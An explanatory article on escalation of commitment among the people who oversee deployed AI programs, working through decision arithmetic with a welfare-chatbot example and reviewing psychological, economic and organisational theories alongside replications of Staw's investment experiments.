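# Escalation of commitment by the people who oversee deployed AI programs

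## What escalation of commitment is, and when continuing is a mistake

Escalation of commitment is the tendency to commit more to a course of action after evidence that it is failing, when the expected future results do not justify doing so. Psychologists and management researchers have studied it since the 1970s, mostly in students, banks and companies. It may also matter for artificial intelligence (AI), because an organisation that deploys an AI program usually has to make several decisions about it, including whether to approve it, how to judge its results and whether to enlarge it. If people keep approving a program despite poor results, they may be escalating or they may have good reasons to continue, and it can be hard for an outsider to tell which.

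Researchers disagree about what counts as escalation of commitment. Rice (2010), in *Escalation of commitment behaviour*, a critical history of the field, found many labels for the phenomenon and conflicting definitions. Some writers call any continuation after bad news escalation. Kelly and Milkman, in *Escalation of Commitment*, use the term only when objective evidence indicates that continuing is unwise, and they point out that putting more into a failing investment is often the best choice. Drummond (2015), in *Knee deep in the big muddy*, similarly describes persistence "beyond an economically defensible point". The narrow definition is more useful for judging decisions because the broad one would count a sensible second attempt as a fault.

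A sunk cost is money, time or effort already spent that no present choice can recover. Arkes and Blumer (1985) showed in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost* that such costs influence decisions, using a story about an airline company. The company has finished 90% of a $10 million project to build a plane invisible to conventional radar when a rival starts selling one that is faster and far more economical. Of 48 students, 41 would spend the remaining $1 million to finish the plane. When 60 other students were asked whether to spend $1 million on starting such a plane against the same rival, only 10 agreed. Sunk costs and escalation overlap but are not the same. O'Brien and Folta (2009) note in *Sunk costs, uncertainty and market exit* that escalation need not involve sunk costs, and that a firm can give in to sunk costs merely by staying where it is.

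An overseer is a person or body, such as a manager, board, council or regulator, with the power to expand, hold or stop a deployed AI program. An expansion decision gives a running program more users, tasks, money or autonomy, whereas the original approval comes before the program has any results. Escalation requires evidence of failure, so a bad original approval is a forecasting error rather than an escalation.

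Programs often keep running without anyone deciding that they should. Drummond calls this entrapment and illustrates it with an experiment by Jerry Rubin and Joel Brockner. They offered participants $8 for solving a crossword or $2.40 for leaving early. The $8 prize began to shrink after three minutes, and the dictionary they had promised participants did not exist. About 87% of participants stayed past three minutes, and more than half waited past the point where the remaining prize was worth more than $2.40. An AI service could keep running in much the same way if its contract renews automatically. Expanding a program usually requires someone to sign off on a known date, after results have come in, so expansions are a better place to look for escalation.

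### The forward-looking test

The forward-looking test compares the future costs and benefits of each option and ignores sunk costs. Future costs include the cost of stopping. Drummond recounts that the consultancy Accenture faced possible penalties of about £1 billion, later reduced to about £650 million, when it decided to leave a project to build electronic records for Britain's National Health Service. Such penalties belong in the comparison because an organization can still avoid them by continuing.

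Suppose a government agency has spent $8 million on a chatbot that answers questions about welfare benefits, and the chatbot often gets them wrong. Expanding it would cost $3 million. There is a 30% chance that a new model will fix the faults, in which case the expansion will yield $7 million in savings and better service; otherwise it will yield nothing. Taking the alternative of no further spending as zero, the expected value of expanding is

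0.3 × $7 million − $3 million = −$0.9 million.

The agency should not expand. Counting the $8 million doesn't change this. The agency loses $8 million if it declines and an average of $8.9 million if it expands, so expanding is still $0.9 million worse. Expansion would pay only if the chance of success were above three in seven, or about 43%.

Now suppose the agency can first run a $0.3 million trial that would show whether the new model fixes the faults. If it does, which has a 30% chance, the agency spends the $3 million and gains $7 million. If it does not, the agency keeps its $3 million. The trial is worth

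0.3 × ($7 million − $3 million) − $0.3 million = $0.9 million.

So a small continuation can be right where the expansion is wrong, on the same facts and the same odds.

| What the agency does | Expected value from today |
|---|---|
| Spends nothing more | $0 |
| Expands now | −$0.9 million |
| Runs the trial, expands only if the model passes | +$0.9 million |
| Runs the trial, expands whatever the result | −$1.2 million |

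The last row matters most for oversight. The trial has value only if the overseer is ready to act on a bad result. If the program will expand whatever the result, running the trial is worse than expanding at once. The trial's value also depends on how reliably it catches a faulty model. If a faulty model has a 20% chance of passing by luck, the value falls from $0.9 million to $0.48 million, and at about 43% it falls to zero.

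### When persistence is sound

The $0.9 million gained by testing first is an example of option value, which is the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. Option value gives overseers a legitimate reason to stay with a program that is losing money, and economists have used it to challenge much of the research on escalation. O'Brien and Folta argue that a firm should leave an industry only when its expected losses exceed the value of the option to stay, because a firm that leaves and later regrets it must pay the costs of entry again. Their data on companies closing business units fit the argument. Uncertainty made firms less likely to leave an industry, but only where the sunk costs of entering and leaving were large.

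O'Brien and Folta conclude that it is rational to consider sunk costs. This is consistent with the forward-looking test because the costs in their argument are ones the firm would have to pay again in future. An agency that closes its chatbot and disperses the team may have to rebuild both. The $8 million then matters to the comparison only as a guide to the cost of restarting.

Past spending can also carry information. Baliga and Ely suggest in *Mnemonomics* that people who no longer remember why they began a project can treat the size of the investment as a clue that they had good reasons. McAfee, Mialon and Mialon (2010) add in *Do Sunk Costs Matter?* that reputation and limits on money and time can also make it rational to react to sunk costs. For the benefits agency, a clue of this kind might justify raising the 30% estimate somewhat, but never adding the $8 million to the expected return.

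Continuing a project after a long run of bad news is not always a mistake. Chulkov (2007), in *Rational Escalation*, modelled a manager who does not know whether a project is good or bad and receives a favourable or unfavourable signal in each period. After each signal, the manager revises the probability of success and then chooses whether to stop, finish the project, or pay for one more signal. In Chulkov's simulations, a manager who maximises value often continues after negative signals, and is more likely to do so when the signals are accurate and when stopping later costs little. Radzicki, Bowen and colleagues (1988), in *The Dynamics of Escalation Phenomenon*, built a simulation that produced the pattern of throwing good money after bad without any error by the decision-maker. Both are models, so they show only that the pattern can arise without a mistake. There is some evidence that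 real managers reason this way. Iowa State University's *Getting real about biz options* describes a 2006 study of 123 firms by Tiwana, Keil and Fichman, which found that some managers stayed with troubled projects as a rational response to the options in them.

It can be hard to judge whether continuing a project is a mistake, as in a software project that Chulkov takes from earlier research. A computer maker, disguised under the name CompuSys, worked from 1981 to 1992 on a system to help its sales staff configure orders correctly. Management meetings received one positive report, then an ambiguous one, then eight negative ones in a row. The company cancelled the project only after three more ambiguous reports and a last negative one. Financial analyses in 1982, 1985 and 1987 put the project's net present value (future gains minus future costs, in today's money) at $43.2 million, $55.7 million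 and $41.1 million. The run of negative reports suggests escalation, but continuing was defensible for years if those forecasts were reasonable. The reports are not enough to determine whether they were, or whether the project's supporters had inflated them and so contributed to the escalation.

Early results are also often noisy, which gives a careful overseer a reason to wait but lets a committed one explain failure away. In the laboratory study *The Effects of Feedback Equivocality On Escalation of Commitment*, subjects repeatedly allocated money to marketing a software product. Those who had received ambiguous early feedback put in more once the results turned bad, while those who had received clear feedback did not. Having a standard for judging the results reduced the effect. This also complicates O'Brien and Folta's finding, since firms that stay in uncertain industries might be valuing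 an option or might be interpreting ambiguous figures too favorably.

Overseers also do not always judge a program by its financial return. *When commitment to failing projects is perfectly rational* (Zulkey, 2023) summarises a review of research on failing information systems by Nicholas Berente and co-authors. The review found that people also justify such projects by innovation, engineering or managerial standards. For example, a council may value being first to use a technology. The forward-looking test can include this benefit if the council states it beforehand and gives it some weight. The benefit deserves suspicion if the council raises it only after the program has failed to produce the savings.

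### Why AI makes the judgement harder

Unlike a bridge or a power station, an AI program that performed badly last year may be running on a different model when its overseer decides whether to continue it. Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the company's public schedule for withdrawing its Claude models, shows that the models dated 2025 and retired by early December 2026 lasted 12 to 14 months from the date in their names. Customers get at least 60 days' notice, and Anthropic advises them to test their applications on newer models well before the old one is retired. An agency that built its chatbot on one of these models has to replace the central component about once a year, whether or not it expands the program, and after each replacement its record of wrong answers is about a model it can no longer buy.

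Work by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, shows how far such a record can go out of date. METR (2026) reports that in an experiment in early 2025, experienced software developers took 19% longer over their tasks when they could use AI tools. In a second experiment, begun that August, developers from the original group took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and new recruits 4% less. Both later estimates are compatible with no effect, and METR regards them as weak evidence, partly because developers who did not want to work without AI stayed out, which probably hid some of the benefit. An overseer who had permanently rejected the tools because of the early result would have relied on a figure that was soon doubtful, while one who had bought more of them without evidence would still have had no reliable measurement to justify the decision.

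Newer models do not improve evenly. *CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven leading models in simulated workplaces. On average they passed 92.8% of the checks whose difficulty was technical, but only 61.3% of those that called for discretion and fairness among colleagues. A model's general capability correlated strongly with its pass rate on most of the work (0.87), but weakly with how well it kept confidences (0.30). The study compared different models rather than successive versions of one product, so applying it to the chatbot is an inference, but a better model will probably fix the chatbot's arithmetic and is less likely to stop it disclosing one claimant's details to another. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) found that accuracy rose much faster than reliability across 15 models released over 24 months. It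 measured reliability by whether a model behaves consistently, withstands small changes in its conditions and predicts its own failures. Newer models have since replaced those 15, so the finding is a reason to test the next version for the particular fault that matters, but it is no basis for predicting that the version will fail.

Overseers can also use the prospect of a better model as an excuse to continue indefinitely. In *What Is Not a Real Option*, Adner and Levinthal (2004) observed that a company can show that a new technology succeeds, by meeting some target, but can never show that it is incapable of succeeding. After a failed test, it remains possible that more time, more money or a different market would have made the difference. They were writing about corporate ventures, but a failed test also cannot disprove the claim that "the next version will fix it", and with AI that claim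 is often true. They argued that a series of investments has option value only if there is a defined point at which the company will abandon it. They acknowledged that rigid limits can kill a project that has failed at its first aim but stumbled on a better one. Ending a program that should continue under the forward-looking test is premature stopping, which is as much an error as escalation.

In the chatbot example, another $0.3 million trial is worth running if the new version has more than a 7.5% chance of fixing the faults, since success would bring a net $4 million. That threshold is low enough that an agency could reasonably test several versions in a row. But each failure should lower its estimate for the next version, unless there is a specific reason to expect that version to do better. An overseer who has no such reason and still puts the chance at 30% after four failed trials has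 not taken those failures into account.

### What a study must show

To demonstrate escalation, a study has to show that the overseer received negative evidence, that their commitment then rose or held steady, and that the program's future prospects did not justify that commitment.

To establish the first condition, a researcher needs minutes, briefings or testimony showing that the decision-maker received the evidence before deciding. Finding the evidence in the organisation's files is not enough, because staff may have softened a bad report before passing it up, or a supplier may have withheld it. An overseer who approves an expansion without knowing about the evidence has not escalated. The commitment must also come after the evidence. Keeping a program's budget unchanged after a bad review counts if it means further spending, but not if an earlier contract had already made that spending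 unavoidable.

Prospects are the hardest part to establish, and the researcher must judge them by what the overseer could have known at the time, because outcomes mislead. Drummond describes how the entrepreneur Bunker Hunt and BP searched for oil in the Libyan desert for seven years and found nothing. When the order came to stop, the rig superintendent drilled another ten feet for luck and struck one of the largest oil fields in the world. Neither this find nor a dry hole would show whether drilling on was a good decision. Laboratory researchers can avoid this problem by writing the prospects into the scenario they give their subjects, or by comparing people who face identical prospects but differ in some other respect. Barry Staw made such a comparison in 1976 with business students who differed in their responsibility for an earlier choice. For a real AI program, someone has to reconstruct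 what the next version seemed likely to do at the time, what would have been lost by stopping, and whether the overseer passed over a cheap trial.

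## Theories of why overseers keep approving

Overseers may have different reasons for continuing to expand a program that fails the forward-looking test. Psychologists have traced this persistence to people's wish to have been right and to how they feel about losses. Economists have argued that managers persist to protect their careers, and organisational researchers have pointed to the staff, suppliers and budgets that come to depend on a program. More than one of these explanations can be true of the same overseer, but they lead to different predictions about who will persist and when, and a remedy for one cause may do nothing about another.

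### Self-justification

According to self-justification theory, which Staw tested on business students in 1976, bad results threaten people's view of themselves as competent. Stopping would mean admitting a mistake, while putting in more money leaves a chance that the first choice will turn out well. Suppose one official approved a benefits chatbot and another has just inherited it. Both expect the same savings from expanding it, but only the first has a past decision to defend.

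The theory predicts a responsibility effect, in which people reinvest more in a failing choice if they made it themselves. The effect should appear even when nobody else will find out who made the choice, because people are trying to justify it to themselves. But finding the effect would not confirm the theory. Wallis and Wallis, in *Descriptive Asymmetries In Evaluative vs Non-Evaluative Framing of The Dollar Auction*, point out that people who choose a project also prefer it to the alternatives, so they may persist because they still think it is the better option.

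Arkes and Blumer proposed a related motive, the desire not to appear wasteful. In their field study, theatre customers who had paid more for a season subscription went to more plays over the next six months. These customers had no mistake to excuse, so a dislike of waste fits their behaviour better than self-justification does. An official who inherits a program may likewise dislike wasting what a predecessor spent on it.

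Arkes and Blumer also found that people who had already sunk money into a project rated its chance of success higher than people who had not. In the chatbot example, expansion pays only if the chance of success is above about 43%. An official whose estimate had drifted from 30% to 45% would approve the expansion without making an arithmetic error. Requiring officials to apply the forward-looking test therefore offers little protection against escalation if the people who approved the program also estimate its chance of success.

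### Prospect theory

Prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky introduced in 1979, holds that people judge an outcome as a gain or loss relative to a reference point, rather than by the total they end up with. Whyte applied the theory to escalation in 1986. In a passage that Wallis and Wallis quote, he argued that people who have had bad news see their next decision as a choice between losses. They may then take a risk they would otherwise refuse, because it offers a way back to where they started.

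Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, estimated how strongly people feel gains and losses of different sizes. Their median estimates give a gain or loss of x the value

v(x) = x^0.88 for gains, and v(x) = −2.25(−x)^0.88 for losses.

With an exponent of 0.88, each further dollar lost hurts slightly less than the one before. The factor of 2.25 makes a loss weigh more than twice as much as an equal gain.

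Suppose an overseer is $10 million down on an AI program. Spending a further $5 million has a 32% chance of recovering the whole $15 million and otherwise recovers nothing. Stopping leaves a loss of $10 million. Expanding leaves an average loss of 0.68 × $15 million = $10.2 million, so the overseer should stop. But measured from the point before the program began, and in millions of dollars, the felt values are

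stopping: v(−10) = −2.25 × 10^0.88 ≈ −17.1

expanding: 0.68 × v(−15) = 0.68 × (−2.25 × 15^0.88) ≈ −16.6.

Expanding feels slightly better, although it is worse on average. Now suppose the overseer treats the $10 million as gone and counts from today. Expanding then offers a 32% chance of gaining $10 million and a 68% chance of losing $5 million, which gives

0.32 × v(10) + 0.68 × v(−5) ≈ 2.4 − 6.3 = −3.9.

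Stopping has a value of zero, so the overseer refuses the same gamble.

| How the overseer counts | Stop | Expand | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected money, in $ million | −10 | −10.2 | Stop |
| Felt value, from before the program | −17.1 | −16.6 | Expand |
| Felt value, from today | 0 | −3.9 | Stop |

The overseer who expands does so because of the exponent, which makes a $15 million loss feel only 1.43 times as bad as a $10 million loss, rather than 1.5 times. People often blame escalation on loss aversion, the extra weight that losses carry, but it has no effect on this overseer's choice. Every outcome the overseer considers is either a loss or zero, so the factor of 2.25 multiplies the value of both options and cancels out. Loss aversion affects the choice only when the overseer counts gains and losses from today, and it then works against expanding.

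The mistake is also fairly small with these numbers. Expansion is worth the money if its chance of success is above 33%, and an overseer who measures gains and losses from before the program began would accept anything above 30%. However, Tversky and Kahneman found that people give too little weight to moderate and high probabilities. Including their estimate of this tendency lowers the overseer's threshold from 30% to about 17%, so the overseer would accept some very poor gambles. An overseer who has written off the $10 million and measures from today makes the opposite mistake. Without the probability weighting, this overseer would demand a 55% chance of success and turn down many worthwhile expansions. An accounting change meant to prevent escalation could therefore lead overseers to stop programs too early.

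These estimates come from 25 graduate students at Berkeley and Stanford, who chose among lotteries worth a few hundred dollars and received $25 regardless of their choices. The median student regarded a 75% chance of losing $100 as no worse than a certain loss of $63, and all 25 mostly took the risk when the chance of a loss was at least 50%. An official deciding about millions of dollars of public money may also favor risk when a loss is likely, but there is little reason to expect the same numbers.

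Prospect theory predicts that overseers who see a loss will take risks to recover it, whether or not they made the original choice. A successor who sees a $10 million loss in the accounts should be as tempted to do so as the person who approved the program. That risk can be abandoning the program. If an AI service is losing a predictable amount and the alternative is an untested system that might recover the losses, an overseer focused on those losses should replace the service, while self-justification would lead the person who chose it to keep it.

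Morgan and Hansen (2006), in *Escalating Commitment To Failing Financial Decisions*, directly compared self-justification and prospect theory. They argued that earlier comparisons had mixed up responsibility with differences in how the choices were worded. Once they removed those differences, prospect theory predicted escalation better, though they limited this conclusion to the setting they tested.

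### Career concerns

Kanodia, Bushman and Dickhaut (1989), in *Escalation Errors and the Sunk Cost Effect*, showed that managers may persist with a bad project without any psychological bias. In their model, a manager chooses between two projects, only one of which suits the conditions. Able managers are more likely to see the conditions in time. A manager who does not see them has to guess, and then learns in private whether the guess was right. If it was wrong, switching projects would be profitable. But employers who see a switch can infer that the manager lacked foresight, and they will offer less pay in future. The manager sticks with the wrong project if the lost pay is greater than the gain from switching.

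A simplified example shows how large the incentive can be. Suppose half of managers are able, and that able managers' programs fail 20% of the time while other managers' programs fail 60% of the time. The chance that a manager is able, given a failure, is

(0.5 × 0.2) ÷ (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.25.

Stopping a program reveals that it failed, which lowers the estimated chance that its manager is competent from 50% to 25%. If a manager thought certainly competent would earn $400,000 more in future pay than one thought certainly incompetent, stopping the program costs the manager 0.25 × $400,000 = $100,000.

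Now suppose the failing program is the benefits chatbot, where expansion loses the agency $0.9 million on average. If the manager's bonus falls by 5% of whatever the agency wastes, expanding costs the manager $45,000 and stopping costs $100,000. Expanding is therefore rational for the manager, though very costly for the agency. The manager would stop only if their share of the waste were above about 11%.

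The example assumes that expanding hides the failure for good. If the failure has a 70% chance of coming out anyway, expanding protects only $30,000 of the manager's future pay on average. That is less than the $45,000 it costs, so the manager stops. The career explanation therefore works best when outsiders have trouble judging results, or when the manager expects to have moved to another job before the failure becomes obvious.

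The example also assumes that employers learn nothing from seeing a program continue. If most managers with failing programs stopped them, employers would see a continuing program as a good sign and estimate a 67% chance that its manager is able. Stopping would then cost a manager about $167,000 instead of $100,000. Managers are therefore most tempted to hide a failure when most other managers stop failing programs. Kanodia and colleagues found the same pattern in their model, where, for some values, managers persist part of the time and switch the rest. In the chatbot example, this would happen when managers bear between about 11% and 19% of the waste.

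Kanodia and colleagues derived several conditions under which managers should stop escalating and switch course. Managers should switch if employers can see the same information they do, since the switch then tells employers nothing new. They should also switch if their reputation is already settled, whether good or bad, or if ability makes little difference to pay. None of these conditions should matter to people who only want to justify a decision to themselves. The two theories therefore differ most clearly when a failure is already public. A manager worried about their career should then stop because they have nothing left to hide, but one who needs to feel competent still has a reason to continue.

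The model can also explain why people seem to respond to sunk costs. Kanodia and colleagues suggest that the later a manager discovers a mistake, the worse it reflects on their foresight. A manager would then switch early, when little has been spent, but persist later, when much more has, even while giving the money itself no weight. So if overseers were found to cling hardest to the most expensive AI programs, that alone would not show that they were committing the sunk-cost fallacy.

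Some experimental evidence supports the career explanation. Berg, Dickhaut and Kanodia (2009), in *The Role of Information Asymmetry in Escalation Phenomena*, found that escalation in their experiments depended heavily on whether the decision-maker knew things that others did not. Evidence from real organisations is harder to collect, because managers who hide failures from employers will hide them from researchers too. Kanodia and colleagues expected documented cases to come only from people whose reputations were safe, for example because a researcher had promised them anonymity. Observers may also trust a leader more just for persisting, which would give managers another reason to continue.

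### Organisational causes

A program can also continue because other people depend on it. Staff may owe their jobs to it, a department may get part of its budget from it, a supplier may have a contract to protect, and a politician may have promised the public that it will work. All of them have a strong reason to defend the program, while the people who would benefit from the money saved may not know it. An overseer who privately thinks the program should end may still approve an expansion to avoid a fight with these groups.

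Some of these pressures come from legitimate future costs to an agency, such as redundancy pay and contract penalties. But the agency does not bear the supplier's lost profit or the department head's loss of status. Organisational pressure leads to escalation when such losses to particular groups count for more in the decision than the interests of the organisation or the public it serves.

In *Organizational Escalation and Exit*, Ross and Staw (1993) studied a well-known example, the Shoreham nuclear power plant in New York State, because almost all earlier research had looked at individuals rather than organisations. The Long Island Lighting Company announced the plant in 1966 at an estimated cost of $75 million. Over the next 23 years the cost rose to more than $5 billion, and the company abandoned the plant under an agreement with the state without operating it. Ross and Staw concluded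 that the case supported a temporal model, in which different causes keep a project going at different stages. However, they chose an extreme case, so it cannot show how often organisational pressures keep projects going.

*Rethinking Project Escalation* (Berente, Salge and colleagues, 2022), the review that Zulkey summarised, found similar evidence in 15 published cases of large information systems in trouble. Decision-makers had usually approved the systems for innovation or a financial return, but afterwards they were more concerned with costs, technical constraints and management issues. If overseers of AI programs behave similarly, they could keep a program that no longer delivers its promised savings because other systems have come to rely on it. Outside scrutiny and changes of leadership helped to reduce commitment in the 15 cases. Those findings also fit the career explanation, since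 outside scrutiny exposes failures and a new leader has no earlier mistake to hide.

Some writers think organisational causes matter more than psychological ones. The online essay *Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?* argues that the convincing examples of sunk-cost bias mostly involve organisations and probably have other causes, such as competition. In *Between a rock and a hard place*, Drummond and Kingstone Hodgson (1996) studied a failing decision in a local government department with a reputation for corruption and incompetence. They accepted that emotional pressures can contribute to escalation but concluded that persisting is not necessarily irrational. A decision can be reasonable for the person making it and still be bad for the public, like the manager's decision in the chatbot example.

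If organisational causes are the main ones, replacing the overseer should make little difference, because the new one would face the same staff, contracts and promises. The more people depend on a program, the longer its overseers should keep approving it. Researchers can measure this without asking overseers about their motives.

### What the theories predict for AI programs

None of these theories was developed for AI, so the predictions below are inferences. They concern officials who run public AI programs, company boards, and regulators that have allowed an AI system onto the market.

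| Explanation | Official | Company board | Regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-justification | Persists most if they approved the program | Directors who voted for it persist more than newer ones | Persists more if the same staff cleared the system |
| Prospect theory | Takes risks when the program is short of its promised savings | Takes risks when AI spending is short of its expected return | Feels little pull from money it did not spend |
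| Career concerns | Persists while outsiders cannot see the results | Receives expansion proposals from executives who are hiding poor results | Persists if withdrawing approval would expose a poor assessment |
| Organisational causes | Persists if jobs and budgets depend on the program | Persists if other products depend on it | Persists if it relies on the industry for expertise or income |

Prospect theory's prediction for a regulator depends on its reference point, the situation against which it measures gains and losses. A regulator that has spent nothing on an AI system may still take the service people now use as its reference point. Ordering the service to close would then be a certain loss, while leaving it running would be a gamble on whether it will do serious harm. The theory predicts that such a regulator would be too tolerant.

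When a company board oversees the program, the career explanation applies mainly to the executives who report to the board. They see the results first and can decide how to present them. Directors who approve an expansion because of a misleading report have not escalated, though the executives who wrote it may have. Frequent model changes could make it easier for executives to escalate, because they can blame a poor result on the old model and propose an expansion with the new one without reporting that the program failed.

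The theories also suggest different remedies. Self-justification suggests giving the decision about expansion to someone who did not originally approve the program. *An empirical test of Staw and Ross's prescriptions* (Barton, Duchon and Dunegan, 1989) was an early test of advice for managing escalation. If replacing the decision-maker works, that does not show that self-justification was the cause, because the career explanation predicts the same result. A new official would not damage their own reputation by revealing a predecessor's mistake.

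Prospect theory suggests changing how staff present the figures. When staff ask a board to approve an expansion, they could leave out the $10 million already lost and show only what each option would cost and bring in from now on. People who measure gains and losses from today may become too cautious, so staff should also give the expected value of each option so the board can see when an uncertain expansion is worth the money.

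If career concerns are the problem, the organisation could publish a program's results as they come in, so that nobody learns anything new about the manager when the program stops. It could also promise not to hold a stopped program against its manager, although Kanodia and colleagues doubted that firms could keep such a promise over a whole career. Or it could pay managers to stop. In the chatbot example, a reward of slightly more than $55,000 would persuade the manager to stop and save the agency $0.9 million. But the reward could also tempt managers to end programs that should continue, so someone else would have to confirm that the program was failing.

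To address the organisational causes, an agency needs to act before anyone depends on the program. It could sign shorter contracts with its suppliers, promise staff other jobs if the program closes, and count savings in its budget only after they appear. Once the program is running, the agency could let a body whose budget does not depend on the program decide whether to expand it. Appointing a new head of the same department would not be enough, because the new head would still need the program's money.

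## Laboratory experiments on personal responsibility and their replications

Much of the laboratory research on escalation is based on the investment task in Staw's 1976 study of business students. Other researchers have since repeated or altered the task, and their results conflict.

### Staw's investment task

Each student played an executive at a company whose two divisions, consumer products and industrial products, were both in decline. The student read ten years of sales and profit figures, then had to give $10 million of extra research money to just one division. The story then jumped forward five years. Some students learned that the chosen division had returned to profit while the other had declined further, and the rest learned the reverse. Each student could then divide another $20 million of research money between the divisions in any proportion.

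Staw combined these two outcomes with two levels of responsibility to make four groups. Of about 240 students, 119 made the first choice themselves, and the rest read that somebody else had made it. *Escalation Bias* (Armstrong, Coviello and Safranek, 1993), which used Staw's case materials, gives his results for the 119. Those students put 64.8% of the new money ($13.0 million) into the division they had chosen if it was failing, but only 46.0% ($9.2 million) if it was succeeding. Bad news made less difference to the students who had not made the first choice, and they gave a failing division far less than the students who had chosen it did.

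Students in Staw's experiment gave more money to a failing division than to a successful one. They also gave a failing division more if they had chosen it themselves, and only this second result is the responsibility effect.

Neither result shows that anyone made a mistake. Armstrong and colleagues point out that the students could not work out which division would earn more in future, so they could have justified investing in either. But the students who had made the first choice saw the same figures as those who had not, so the divisions' prospects cannot explain the gap between the two groups' investments. The first group may have given the failing division too much, or the second may have given it too little.

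### Whether bad news increases investment

Staw's more surprising result, that people give more to a failure than to a success, has mostly not held up. Armstrong and colleagues ran his task with 365 students, most of them in New Zealand, but used an advertising or product design budget instead of a research budget. All of the students made the first choice themselves. On average, they reinvested 54.1% after bad news and 55.2% after good news. None of the seven comparisons showed a statistically significant increase after bad news, and in five of them the students gave less. Each group had only 11 to 41 students, so any single comparison could have missed a moderate effect.

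*Individual Differences and the Escalation of Commitment Paradigm* (Singer and Singer, 1986) kept Staw's design but ran only the condition in which he had found the most reinvestment, where students had chosen the failing division themselves. According to Armstrong and colleagues, the 96 subjects gave that division 46% of the money, compared with 64.8% in Staw's study. A change of setting cannot explain this difference. Subjects who believed that events were mostly outside their control cut the division's funding, while those who believed they controlled events divided the money about equally.

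*Biased Information Processing in the Escalation Paradigm* (Schultze, Pfeiffer and Schulz-Hardt, 2012) reports an experiment in Germany that reproduced Staw's result. About 90 students made the first choice and then had €8 million to allocate. They gave their division 59% of it after bad results and 46% after good ones. The gap was smaller (47% versus 39%) among students who first had to choose extra information to read, even though the researchers never showed it to them.

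An overseer who gives a failing AI program a smaller funding increase than a successful one has still escalated if the failing program's prospects did not justify any increase. The responsibility effect is therefore more important to check than whether people spend more on failures than on successes.

### Whether having made the choice matters

A large test of the responsibility effect found no sign of it. In *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (2021) translated Staw's task into Polish and gave it to 425 people recruited by word of mouth, on social media and through a paid online panel. They excluded anyone who took less than 200 seconds or more than 3,000, which left 365. These participants gave more to successful divisions than to failing ones, whether or not they had made the first choice themselves. Nor did responsibility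 matter more after bad results than after good ones (p = 0.70). Białek and colleagues call the greater investment in successful divisions consistent with Staw, but Staw's students gave more to failing divisions when they were responsible for the first choice.

Schultze and colleagues got a different result in three of their four experiments. The table shows the share of the available money that students put back into a failing division. The last column, calculated from the published results, gives the difference as a fraction of the standard deviation, which measures how much individual students varied.

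| Experiment | Students compared | Made the first choice | Did not | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89 | 47% | 45% | 0.1 |
| 2 | 204 | 50% | 43% | 0.3 |
| 3 | 164 | 57% | 43% | 0.6 |
| 4 | 204 | 50% | 39% | 0.6 |

Białek and colleagues had about 50% more participants than Staw, but only half of them saw a failing division. With roughly 90 people in each of the two groups that matter, they would almost certainly have detected an effect as large as those in the third and fourth German experiments, but had only a slightly better than even chance of detecting an effect as small as that in the second. So their result is good evidence against a large effect in their setting, but weak evidence against a small one.

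The studies also differed in ways that could have affected the result. Staw and the German researchers asked participants who made the first choice to explain it in writing. Białek and colleagues left this step out because they thought it mixed responsibility with the effects of thinking harder about the case, but writing down reasons may well help commit people to a choice. The Polish participants also worked online, and the survey did not check whether they had understood the story.

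The difference in responsibility between the groups may also have been too small. Schultze and colleagues asked students how responsible they felt for the future of the division, on a scale from 0 to 10. Those who had made the first choice averaged between 8.2 and 8.5, but those who had not averaged between 6.0 and 7.5. The two groups were closest in the first experiment, where responsibility made almost no difference to investment. Someone who inherits an AI program may likewise feel responsible for it from the first day. If so, comparing old and new overseers would understate the effect of feeling responsible.

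Other replications fall between these results. Martens and Orzen (2021), in *Escalating commitment to a failing course of action*, re-examined Staw's finding with the methods of experimental economics, which normally require paying subjects according to their decisions and not deceiving them. They varied whether subjects had made the earlier investment, whether the news about it was good or bad, and whether the news came with a gain or a loss. Subjects reacted differently to bad news when it came with a financial loss and when they were responsible for the investment. This supports the idea that responsibility matters, but reacting differently does not necessarily mean investing more.

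*A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment*, published in *Personality and Social Psychology Bulletin* in June 2025, found partial support for Staw. The researchers had registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to choose a favourable analysis afterwards. FORRT's online atlas of replications also lists a mixed result for Schultze and Schulz-Hardt (2022), who studied what happens when responsibility passes from one person to another.

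Staw's task has no right answer, but a card game in *Exploring the determinants of reinvestment decisions* (2023) does. Players bet against a computer in a simplified form of poker, for a bonus of up to €7.80. The game reveals one shared card after each bet, and the bets cost 10, 20, 40, 80 and finally 160 points. A player who reaches the last bet has already put in 150 points and has 160 left. Quitting keeps the 160, while betting them returns 620 points for a win and nothing for a loss. Ignoring ties, the last bet is worth making if the chance of winning is above

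160 ÷ 620 ≈ 26%.

This threshold is the same whether the player or the computer placed the earlier bets. But in the first experiment, in which 51 people played 100 rounds each, players were more likely to keep betting if they had placed the earlier bets themselves. The same was true in two further experiments, even compared with rounds in which an algorithm had placed the earlier bets optimally. Players who had placed the earlier bets were more likely to stay in too long, and those who took over from the computer were more likely to quit too early. A responsibility effect can therefore include newcomers stopping too early as well as escalation by those who made the first choice.

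Together, these experiments make a small or moderate effect of responsibility on escalation more likely than no effect, but the effect does not appear reliably. *Psychological antecedents of escalation behavior* (1996), a study of 257 undergraduates, found that responsibility and bad results both contributed to escalation, but that escalation could occur without them.

### Choosing a project or merely favouring it

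The responsibility effect could come from preference, as Wallis and Wallis suggested, because people who inherit a project are less likely to favour it than people who chose it. Suppose that after bad news people reinvest $12 million in a division they favour and $8 million in one they do not, regardless of who made the first choice. If 90% of the people who made the choice favour the division, they will reinvest on average

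0.9 × $12 million + 0.1 × $8 million = $11.6 million.

If only half of the people who inherited it favour it, they will reinvest an average of $10 million. A researcher who compared only the averages would find an apparent responsibility effect of $1.6 million, although responsibility had no influence.

Schulz-Hardt, Thurow-Kröning and Frey (2009), in *Preference-based escalation*, tested this explanation in two experiments, one on hypothetical reinvestment and the other on how long people stuck with a task strategy. People who had favoured the first choice without making it reinvested about as much, and persisted about as long, as people who had made it. Responsibility had no further effect once the researchers accounted for preferences. The tendency to reinvest more in a failing choice that one favoured from the start, whether or not one made it, is called the preference effect.

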